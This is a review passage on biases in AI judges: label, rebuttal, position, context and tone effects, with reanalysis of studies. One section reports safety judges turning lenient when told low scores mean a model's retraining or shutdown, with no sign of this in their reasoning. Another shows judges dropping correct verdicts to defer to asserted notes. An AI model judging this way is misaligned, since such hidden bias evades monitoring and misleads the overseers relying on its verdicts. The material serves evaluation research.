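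In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators chose between human and AI versions of a literary style. Human evaluators chose the AI's version 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. In the pairwise model, the "AI" label therefore lowers a version's log-odds of being chosen by about 0.28 compared with the "human" label, which is half the difference between the log-odds of those two percentages. AI evaluators also favoured the "human" label. Their bias was about as large with two other pairs of labels, one of which called the AI "award-winning", so it doesn't depend on one wording.

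### A user's rebuttal

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether a model treats a conflicting answer differently when it comes from a user. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In the conversational setting, a user replied with the conflicting answer and its full reasoning. In the judging setting, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. On average, the models chose the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time in the conversational setting and 43.6% of the time in the judging setting.

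The models differed widely, as these five show:

| Model | User's rebuttal | Side by side | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | +1.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | +1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | −0.35 |

The framing effect varies widely between models, so the judge-by-framing term should be large. The effect depends much less on whether the model's original answer was right than on which model is judging. Averaged over the eight models, the rebuttal added about 0.6 logits when the original answer was right and 0.45 when it was wrong.

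Besides the speaker, the two settings also differ in their instructions and in that the model has already committed to an answer in conversation. Instructions alone can have a large effect. The model changed 24.1% of its answers when the user gave only the conflicting answer and asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis, compared with 84.5% when the user simply told it what the answer should be.

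To see which setting improves accuracy, Kim and Khashabi took the share of wrong answers that the models corrected and subtracted the share of right answers that they abandoned. The difference was 24.6 points for the side-by-side comparison, 21.1 for the full rebuttal and 17.1 for the bare assertion. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disputed answer as a comparison in a new session.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) applied a similar challenge to judges that had already chosen between two replies. About 49% of verdicts changed after a challenge, and 74% when the challenge appealed to authority, while none changed after a neutral follow-up. Agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. But the challenge always favoured the reply the judge had rejected, so a judge persuaded by the suggestion would look the same as one that gives up its verdict whenever someone objects.

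A second test balanced which reply the challenge favoured. Verdicts still changed more often than after a neutral follow-up, but they did not shift overall towards the suggested reply (−0.018 on the study's measure of steering). An additive model would therefore estimate the challenge's severity as near zero, even though the challenge makes verdicts less reliable. A model with a separate discrimination for each framing could detect this loss of reliability, because after a challenge the verdict depends less on the difference in quality between the replies.

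### Stated consequences of the verdict

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges how their scores would affect the model being evaluated. Low scores would lead to retraining in one condition and permanent shutdown in another. In a third, high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3) labelled 1,520 fixed replies as safe or unsafe under each condition and under a neutral prompt. The largest effect they highlight involved ambiguous replies from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The deployment framing reduced the share that DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%.

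Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 combinations of judge, dataset, reply type and consequence showed no shift or a lenient one. Their appendix tables give slightly different totals, with 46 lenient, 10 unchanged and 16 stricter. The leniency is also concentrated in one dataset:

| Dataset | Lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | Average shift in "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
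| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

Some of the effect probably belongs in the reply-by-framing term, because a uniform shift would not produce this difference between two sets of safety questions. On general questions, which are not among these 72 combinations, the judges called refusals unsafe more often when the prompt mentioned consequences. For DeepSeek-V3, the increase ranged from 3.8 to 11.3 points.

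The largest shifts in percentage points were on ambiguous replies, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the judges' lower confidence there. But the same change in logits looks larger near the middle of a percentage scale. Qwen's verdicts on HarmBench under the shutdown framing show how much the choice of scale matters:

| Replies | Unsafe, neutral prompt | Unsafe, shutdown framing | Shift in points | Shift in logits |
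|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10.0% | 7.3% | −2.7 | −0.34 |
| Ambiguous | 38.7% | 33.3% | −5.3 | −0.23 |
| Openly harmful | 96.0% | 92.0% | −4.0 | −0.74 |

Judgments of the ambiguous replies shifted most in percentage points but least in logits. Each row reflects a net change of 4 to 8 replies out of 150, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. These data give no clear reason to prefer a Rasch model with an interaction to one with a single severity.

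It is also uncertain whether the stakes caused the leniency. All three framings added a paragraph about an important evaluation, which the neutral prompt lacked. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment framing to make judges stricter, because a lenient verdict could release a harmful model. Judges instead became more lenient on average, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to a trained tendency to avoid conflict. The added paragraph might have had this effect whatever consequence it described. A control paragraph about a routine evaluation with no consequences would test this.

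Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words related to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that monitoring a judge's reasoning would miss the bias. The result needs checking, because the search terms included "production" and "consequence", which are likely to appear at least occasionally in reasoning about harmful replies.

### A verdict from an earlier reviewer

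Judges of agent work often have tools to inspect files or run tests before deciding whether an AI agent completed its task. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied whether these tools protect judges from a false verdict in the prompt. Four judges assessed about 980 records of agent work from five datasets. Each judge first assessed a record three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note in which a domain expert confidently stated the opposite verdict, and repeated the three assessments.

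| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if every note is false | Accuracy with true and false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The judges had similar accuracy without the note but differed greatly in how much they deferred to it, which is a judge-by-framing interaction. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when every note was false, so a developer who chose the most accurate judge without testing framings would have picked it. The share of verdicts that the expert's note overturned also varied by dataset, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3 on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). Averaged across judges and datasets,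 the expert's note overturned 31% of verdicts, while a hedged remark from someone who had only skimmed the work overturned 11%.

A note that the work had failed usually had more effect than a note that it had succeeded. On database tasks, for example, the failure note overturned 61% of correct verdicts and the success note overturned 34%. The pattern reversed on software repairs, where the figures were 21% and 36%. A rater model should therefore treat the two notes as separate framings and let their severities vary by task type.

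Most of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts came from trusting the note too much, not from a lack of checking. Other models compared each judge's work with and without the note, and they classified 67% to 75% of these cases as over-trust, meaning that the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they took more steps, while the other two judges changed theirs less often. The extra steps may not be the cause, because harder records may both need more steps and be easier to misjudge.

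Brown and colleagues then varied the note's source and placement for Sonnet, using records of failed work and a fixed list of possible errors. The note named every error on the list. They measured the effect as the share of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet marked as present after reading the note.

| Source of the note | Effect |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8% |
| Reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source | 61.9% |
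| Automated checker | 53.5% |
| Another AI judge | 38.1% |

The expert's note had its full effect in the system prompt (77.2% in this test) and slightly less in a user message at the end (65.6%). It had about half the effect (34% to 43%) among the agent's own messages, even when it appeared 25 times. There was no answer key for the individual errors, so these percentages measure how far the judge moved. Each source had only one wording, and the sentence about another AI judge used a different verb from the rest, so part of the gap between sources may come from the wording.

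### Separating the speaker from the assertion

A note from an expert contains a source and a claim. Hu and Qu measured their effects separately with six small open-weight models answering questions from seven datasets. After each model's first answer, they inserted text and asked the question again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
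|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

The bare assertion adds about 2.1 logits to the effect of the neutral reminders, and the expert panel adds another 0.7. Naming ordinary people reduces the effect. When the models answered without seeing the options, the panel's advantage over the bare assertion shrank from 12.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

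These models were answering questions, not judging replies, so the effect sizes may not carry over to AI judges. But Sonnet showed a similar pattern in the study by Brown and colleagues. A claim with no source had most of the effect of the expert's claim, and a note that named a source without claiming anything had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. A framing study should therefore treat the claim and its source as separate facets.

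A judge might also treat "Is this statement correct?" differently from "Is this speaker correct?". No published experiment seems to compare the two questions directly. The closest is *BayesBench* (2026), in which models assessed who was at fault in personal disputes, either as observers or in conversation with one of the people involved. Conversation consistently increased errors when that person was at fault. However, when cases where the person was and wasn't at fault were weighted equally, the average error changed by more than one standard error for only a few models, and substantially only for Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B. For most models, this suggests that the speaker gets a more favourable verdict whether or not it is deserved, which is a reply-by-framing interaction with almost no main effect.

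### When a framing is legitimate evidence

An irrelevant framing doesn't change how likely a reply is to meet the rubric. The filename in Popov's experiment is irrelevant because the judge can read the whole document and only has to assess its writing. An informative framing does change that likelihood, so a judge that ignores it may be making a mistake. How much a judge should respond depends on the source's reliability:

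log-odds of a pass after the note = log-odds before + ln(P(note if the reply passes) / P(note if the reply fails))

Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time reports that a reply fails. The reviewer would report this with probability 0.1 if the reply passes and 0.9 if it fails, so the judge's log-odds of a pass should fall by ln 9, or about 2.2. A judge that put the probability of a pass at 75% should lower it to 25% and change its verdict, while one that started at 99% should lower it to 92% and keep its verdict. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

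Brown and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. Without the note, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 records into a database and passed the work with 0.99 confidence. With the note, it confirmed the copying again but failed the work, explicitly deferring to the expert. This is an error even if the expert is usually right. But some of the other overturned verdicts may have been uncertain to begin with, and changing those could be reasonable. The researchers always chose a note that contradicted the judge's first verdict, and the judge had no information about this. The share of overturned verdicts therefore overstates how often the judges responded unreasonably.

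The notes also corrected some mistakes, about a third of them through a useful check that the judge hadn't made without the note. With an instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts, the note overturned 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but corrected only 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. If 75% of the original verdicts are right and notes contradict all of the verdicts, right or wrong, the instruction prevents about 10 errors per 100 verdicts and loses 4 or 5 corrections. The balance would be less favourable if the reviewer objected mostly when the judge was wrong.

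A judge can err by not responding to a framing that should affect its judgment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges read debates in which a label showed whether each quotation was verified. With the original prompts, a judge trusted unverified quotations as much as verified ones. With clearer instructions, it gave unverified quotations less weight. If a framing study counted every response to a label as an error, the original prompts would have scored better.

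Evidence of this kind can also be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on documents that cited replaced clauses, some with a status line that wrongly listed the old clause as in force. Qwen2.5-14B caught 41% of the faults without status information and 7% with the wrong status line. A Gemma model caught 32% and 31%, respectively. The comparison covers only nine clauses, so it can't establish a general difference between the models. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that Gemma is the better judge, because Gemma might also ignore correct status lines.

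To find out, a developer needs both true and false notes in known proportions. For an irrelevant framing, the target severity is zero. For an informative one, it is the shift that the source's reliability justifies, such as 2.2 logits for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. However, if the developer plans to combine the judge's score with the reviewer's verdict later, the judge should not see the verdict, because the final result would otherwise count the reviewer's opinion twice.

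## Evidence on turn order

The order of competing replies, the position of a passage within a dialogue, and the items judged earlier in the same context can each affect an AI judge's verdict. Each effect needs a separate experiment and remedy.

### Which reply comes first

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four language models wrote the summaries, each limited to about a tenth of its article's length because judges tend to prefer longer summaries. Each judge saw all 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The researchers ran the test once with the article before the summaries and once with it after.

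Judges picked the same slot in both orders in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Because the two summaries swap slots between orders, picking the same slot twice reverses the verdict.

| Judge | Article | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% |
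| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. For three of the four judges, moving the article changed which slot they favoured, so an estimate of position bias applies only to the prompt layout that produced it.

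The table also shows whether the bias is the same for every pair. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, and one slot has the same advantage in every comparison, all the judge's reversals will favour that slot. DeepSeek's reversals come close to this pattern when the article is first. GPT-OSS-120b, with the article last, reversed about equally often in each direction, so its average position effect is near zero even though almost a quarter of its verdicts changed. These reversals must come from position effects that differ between pairs, or from chance, since this judge can give different verdicts on identical calls.

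*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated position effects for three judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. Its model resembles the pairwise model with a position term but also allows ties. Doubling its coefficient gives the position term in logits, and a negative value means the judge favours the second slot.

| Judge | Coefficient | Position term | Second of two equally good summaries wins (ties excluded) |
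|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 99% |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the biases of different judges cancel when their verdicts are combined, but the estimates for these three judges are all in the same direction, so a simple vote among them would keep the bias. The model used by Zhang and colleagues corrects each judge by its own estimate, which works whatever the direction of the bias.

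The same judge can also favour different slots in different studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both of these studies, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which used pairs of good chatbot answers, on 21 of 29 questions it chose the first slot most of the time.

A position effect can only change which reply is more likely to win if it is larger than the difference in quality between the replies. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one model was clearly stronger than the other and won overall in all 10 repeated runs, whichever slot its replies were in. Tests for position bias should therefore include pairs of similar quality.

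### Allowing ties

Some reversals may happen because the judge can't tell which of two summaries is better but has to name a winner. Zarei and colleagues repeated the test with an "Equal" option, and outright reversals fell in seven of the eight settings. But judges sometimes called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Counting these cases as disagreements too, the total disagreement rate rose in six settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2%, of which 12.8 points were outright reversals.

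DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the new tie option in only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Adding the option therefore changed its choices between the summaries.

In a more elaborate procedure, the judge assessed four criteria separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them, and could call a tie. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge assessed the same criteria without the analysis or the ties. This comparison overstates the procedure's benefit, because splitting the verdict into criteria had raised disagreement in seven of eight settings. Compared with the original forced choice on overall quality, the full procedure still lowered disagreement in seven settings, but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

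Much of the gain in consistency comes from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%, compared with 47% to 76% under the original forced choice. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the ties were correct.

### What judging both orders achieves

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant advantage of one slot, as in the pairwise model. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies this to graded verdicts, which run from +2 (the first reply is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). The position effect cancels there too, except for some distortion when a verdict would fall outside the scale.

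Averaging over the two orders removes the order effect only if both replies gain equally from coming first. Suppose A gains 0.2 points and B gains 1.4, perhaps because B is long and the judge reads it less carefully in second place. If A is really better by 0.5, the judge favors A by 0.7 when A comes first and B by 0.9 when B comes first. On average, B looks better by 0.1, and repeating both calls would not correct the error.

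Balancing also doesn't settle the pairs whose verdicts reverse when the order changes. With forced choices, such a pair ends in a draw, with one win for each reply, and the balanced average doesn't show how many draws came from reversals. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b had almost no average preference for either slot but still reversed its verdict on nearly a quarter of pairs. The developer should therefore estimate the interaction between replies and order as a separate variance component, with at least two calls in each order to distinguish it from chance. In the constructed study, this component is 0.04, four times the 0.01 for the main effect of order.

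The overall reversal rate can reveal strong position bias even without repeated calls. If a judge ignores the replies and picks the first slot with probability *p*, it picks the same slot in both orders, and so reverses its verdict, with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 50% for a judge that chooses at random and higher for one that favors either slot. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to a *p* of 0.88. A Qwen judge reversed on 42.1%, which could be due to chance, position bias, or both.

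Counting reversed pairs as draws also makes real preferences look weaker. That study measured how much judges' preferences depended on model family, and the result was about three times as high among pairs with a consistent winner as among all pairs. A developer should report the share of reversed pairs next to the balanced result, because a weak overall preference may mean either that the judge has no preference or that it has one that position often overrode.

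Removing position bias may not improve agreement with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the possible scores in a rubric, because some judges favour scores in certain positions. With 10 calls per item, balanced orders gave a higher correlation with human scores than one fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased judges. The other four comparisons were inconclusive.

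### Why a reliability coefficient can miss a constant bias

Repeated calls in one order can't reveal a constant position bias. Even when a study uses both orders, the bias may stay hidden if the developer reports only the generalizability coefficient.

In the constructed study, average scores in the two positions differ by 0.14 points. With only two positions, the variance component for order is half the square of that difference, or about 0.01. If the difference were one point, the component would be 0.5. Eρ² for one call would stay at 0.70 because the ranking doesn't change, but Φ would fall from 0.64 to 0.42.

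Φ reflects the shift only if the study uses both positions. If the scored reply always came first, the order component would disappear, and any effect of that position specific to a reply would count as part of that reply's quality. Φ would then be (0.60 + 0.04) / 0.93 = 0.69, whether the position shifted scores by 0.14 points or by a full point.

### Where a passage falls within a dialogue

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested whether the position of an unsafe remark in a dialogue changes how safety judges react to it. The study started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote unsafe replacements in eight categories, such as harassment and deception, at five levels of severity. This produced 24,000 dialogues with synthetic speech and transcripts, each with one replaced turn.

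The judges scored each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the average drop in score from the harmless originals, taken at the severity level where the drop is smallest. The position gap is the absolute difference in sensitivity between dialogues with an unsafe last turn and those with an unsafe first turn, averaged over the dialogue lengths.

| Judge | Input | Sensitivity | Position gap |
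|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio | transcript | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio | transcript and audio | 0.231 | 0.294 |

LLaMA was the most sensitive judge, but its sensitivity also depended the most on position. Adding audio increased Qwen2-Audio's position gap tenfold but left its overall sensitivity almost unchanged, so a developer who compared only overall sensitivity would have missed the larger gap.

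The gaps are averages of absolute values, so they don't show whether early or late remarks had more effect, and chance differences make them larger. With only 100 original dialogues across eight lengths, a small gap such as 0.029 may be mostly chance, but gaps near 0.3 are harder to explain by chance.

Part of a gap between positions might also be justified, because a careful person might score the dialogues differently. GPT-4o wrote a different unsafe remark for each position, while the surrounding turns stayed the same. When the first turn is unsafe, the speakers carry on as if nothing had happened, but when the last turn is unsafe, the dialogue ends on a threat or an insult. The dialogues are also synthetic and in English, and each has one unsafe turn, so they don't cover harm that builds up gradually.

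Balancing can't remove this effect when a judge scores real dialogues, because reordering the turns would change a dialogue's meaning. Ivry and Watanabe suggest scoring turns locally when stability matters, but a judge may then miss remarks that are harmful only in light of earlier turns.

### What the judge scored earlier

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how earlier verdicts affect a judge's next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, depending on the condition. With 10 repetitions per condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls, excluding duplicates.

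Temkit reports an average shift of −0.054, or about five percentage points, and interprets it as a move towards "no". The study's own formula doesn't support this reading. It measures the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly negative and balanced histories, but the change in "yes" answers after mostly positive ones. Expressed as changes in "yes" answers, the results all point the same way:

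| Earlier answers | Published shift | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 in "no" | +11.3 points |
| half "no", half "yes" | −0.101 in "no" | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 in "yes" | +5.3 points |

On average, a history of earlier verdicts raised the share of "yes" answers by about nine points. The published figure of five points comes from averaging shifts with opposite meanings. Other results in the study also show a shift toward "yes". For two models, the probability of starting with "Yes" rose after both negative and positive histories. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five borderline comments in all 10 runs with no history, but approved each one in all 10 runs after a mostly negative history.

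The effect was larger for items on which a model was uncertain. The published shift averaged −0.041 for items where the model's 10 answers without a history were all the same, and −0.135 for items where they were most divided. Shifts were similar after 5 and 50 earlier questions. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception, as its probability of starting with "Yes" kept rising between 5 and 50 questions.

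The size of the average shift is uncertain because 7.09% of the responses contained no clear yes or no. Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers. They were more common without a history (9.7%) than with one (6.3% to 7.4%), so the missing data could bias the comparison. The average shift divided by its standard deviation is −0.17, but could range from −0.03 to −0.32 under extreme assumptions about the missing answers. Temkit also replaced an earlier parser that was biased towards "no", which changed the figure from −0.14 to −0.17 on the data then available. The two Gemini models completed less than a fifth as many calls as most other models.

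### Whether the place of earlier verdicts matters

Temkit also placed five mostly negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-question history, with balanced verdicts in the other 45 places. The average shifts were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and Temkit concludes that position doesn't matter. Ivry and Watanabe found large position gaps in spoken dialogues, but they moved a passage that was part of the scored text, while Temkit moved verdicts on other items.

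Temkit's test is also too weak to support the conclusion. It covered two models on code review. With a fully balanced history, the same models shifted by −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, which averages about the same as the shifts for the three placements. The 45 balanced verdicts could therefore explain the whole effect, regardless of where the five negative ones were placed. When Temkit replaced the history with general-knowledge questions, the shifts shrank to −0.05 and −0.18, so most of the effect came from having judged other items.

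*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) provides better evidence that recent verdicts matter. Three judges accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because each proposal appears only once per batch, so the proposals remaining after an acceptance are slightly worse on average. This effect can produce a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points, compared with the 6.4 observed.

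Li and Ding avoid this problem by estimating each proposal's quality in their model, and they still find that all three judges were less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one. For Gemini, only the immediately preceding verdict had a clear effect, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 the last three did. This contrast effect fits the AMEL results, where "yes" answers rose more after mostly negative histories than after mostly positive ones. Position can also matter for an asserted verdict, as Brown and colleagues found when they moved a reviewer's note.

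### When a fresh context helps

A fresh context removes the influence of earlier items if the new call contains only the instructions, the rubric and the item being judged. Putting many items in one prompt is cheaper but can change many individual verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. For harmful comments and short exam answers, assigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, although the models' overall ability to separate good items from bad ones hardly changed. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

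Shuffling the items in a batch helps less than using a fresh context. Xie and Alanwar judged each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but 52% to 60% of the verdict changes between batches remained. One reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change which items share the prompt. The majority verdict over 15 independent batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions, so batching also shifts verdicts systematically.

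Averaging over shuffled batches can also mislead a developer who compares two groups of items. A context effect of one logit raises a 50% chance of acceptance to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. The effect therefore changes the gap in acceptance rates between groups of different quality, and Li and Ding show that averaging over more batches doesn't remove this distortion. They recommend a model on the log-odds scale with terms for the preceding verdict, the first position in a batch and the batch's overall severity. Averaging is usually adequate if the aim is only to find the best item, and Williams orders can make it more efficient. In these orders, every item occupies each position equally often and directly follows every other item equally often.

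A new call doesn't help if its prompt includes earlier verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a previous score can reach a judge through a tag on a revised text or a label from an earlier stage of the system. The developer has to remove these tags and labels too. A new call also can't remove the effect of order within a pair of replies or within a dialogue, because the prompt still has to include both replies or all the turns.

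Sometimes the other items are a legitimate part of the judgement, for example when a panel has to choose the best proposals from a particular set. Judging each proposal alone would answer a different question, so the developer should keep the set together and balance its order. For independent items, Xie and Alanwar recommend judging each ambiguous item in its own prompt and reusing the model's stored processing of the shared instructions, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

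## Evidence on tone

Tone can enter an AI judge's prompt through the instruction, which a developer can word politely or rudely, and through the text to be scored, which can be confident, hesitant, warm or sad. The politeness of the instruction doesn't change how good the text is, so any effect it has on the score is an error. It is harder to tell whether an effect of the text's own tone is an error, because some rubrics give credit for tone.

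### Rude and polite instructions

Zhang and Li tested whether the politeness of the instruction changes how AI judges score search results. They used 3,498 query-passage pairs from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations in which human assessors had scored each passage's relevance from 0 to 3. Five judges scored every pair twice, and three larger models scored a fixed 40% of the pairs.

Every prompt contained the same rubric and output format, surrounded by one of 15 wordings. There were three wordings for each of five politeness levels, from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to deferential ("I would be incredibly grateful"). A politeness classifier ranked the levels in the intended order. The table shows agreement with the human scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column is the variation between politeness levels divided by the variation between wordings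 of the same level.

| Judge | Rude | Neutral | Deferential | Between / within levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.484 | 0.430 | 0.483 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.324 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.424 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.482 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.454 | 0.441 | 0.394 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.366 | 0.73 |
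| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.422 | 0.445 | 0.439 | 2.35 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Flash shows a clear pattern, with higher agreement at both extremes of tone than at neutral. The gains are 0.054 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.070) and 0.053 (0.040 to 0.066). The drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from a single deferential wording, which lowered agreement from 0.45 to 0.27 even though the classifier rated it as polite as the other two.

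Zhang and Li analysed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, separately. It produced 120% more reasoning tokens after rude prompts than after neutral ones, but agreed least with the human scores.

### Towards or away from human strictness

Zhang and Li explain these results as changes in how strictly a judge scores. Their formula predicts whether a tone will raise or lower agreement:

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

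Δ is the judge's average score under the neutral tone minus the human average, so a positive value means the judge is too lenient. D is the change in the judge's average from the neutral tone to another tone. If A is negative, the tone brings the judge's average closer to the human one, so agreement should rise; it should fall if A is positive.

DeepSeek had a Δ of +0.543 and became stricter at both extremes, so D was negative. The paper doesn't give the size of D, so the values below are constructed.

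| D | Distance from the human average | A | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 0.743 | +0.200 | falls |
| −0.20 | 0.343 | −0.200 | rises |
| −0.80 | 0.257 | −0.286 | rises |
| −1.20 | 0.657 | +0.114 | falls |

DeepSeek's ratings are 0.543 points more lenient than the human average, so any drop smaller than twice that, 1.086 points, brings them closer to it. A larger drop makes them more than 0.543 points too strict.

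Zhang and Li compared A with the change in agreement for seven judges (all but Gemini 3.1 Pro) under the four non-neutral tones. The rank correlation was −0.799, in the predicted direction. But both quantities came from the same scores, so a few odd scores could have affected both. Zhang and Li therefore split the queries into two halves, calculated A on one half and the change in agreement on the other, and swapped the halves. The correlation was still −0.683. When they reassigned each judge's full set of results at random, a correlation this strong was rare (p = 0.019).

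The result doesn't depend on DeepSeek alone, since the full-data correlation is −0.680 without it. However, all seven judges were too lenient under the neutral tone, a tendency that *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also describes for relevance judges. The experiment therefore can't show whether a tone that increases leniency would improve agreement for a judge that starts out too strict.

### Why higher agreement need not mean better judgement

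Suppose human assessors score four passages 0, 1, 1 and 2, and an AI judge scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3, so they agree on none. A rude instruction that lowers each of the judge's scores by one point makes the two agree on all four, although the judge distinguishes good passages from poor ones no better than before. If a more lenient panel had scored the passages 1, 2, 2 and 3, the same instruction would have reduced agreement from four passages to none.

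In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* by Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), the effect of a lenient preamble on agreement with human graders depended on how the model graded without it. On a computer vision exam marked out of 35, GPT-5.4 gave 4.45 points too few on average, and a preamble telling it to be lenient cut its average error from 4.69 to 2.69 points. On a machine learning exam, the same preamble made the model far too generous and raised its average error from 4.30 to 8.30 points. The preamble gives an instruction as well as setting a tone.

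The same explanation may apply to judges with assigned personalities. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, found that prompting relevance judges to be disagreeable consistently raised their agreement with human labels. They suggest that a critical attitude may help judges distinguish levels of relevance. But a disagreeable judge may simply give lower scores, which would also raise agreement if the judge was too lenient without the prompt.

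A developer can distinguish these explanations by checking whether the ranking improves. In Zhang and Li's experiment, ranking quality hardly changed. The largest average change in NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.011 across all 32 combinations of judge and non-neutral tone. Some passages did change places. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.743 to 0.947. In a ranking without ties, 0.743 means that about one pair of passages in eight swapped order. Zhang and Li don't report τ for repeated runs of the same wording, so some of this reordering may be run-to-run noise.

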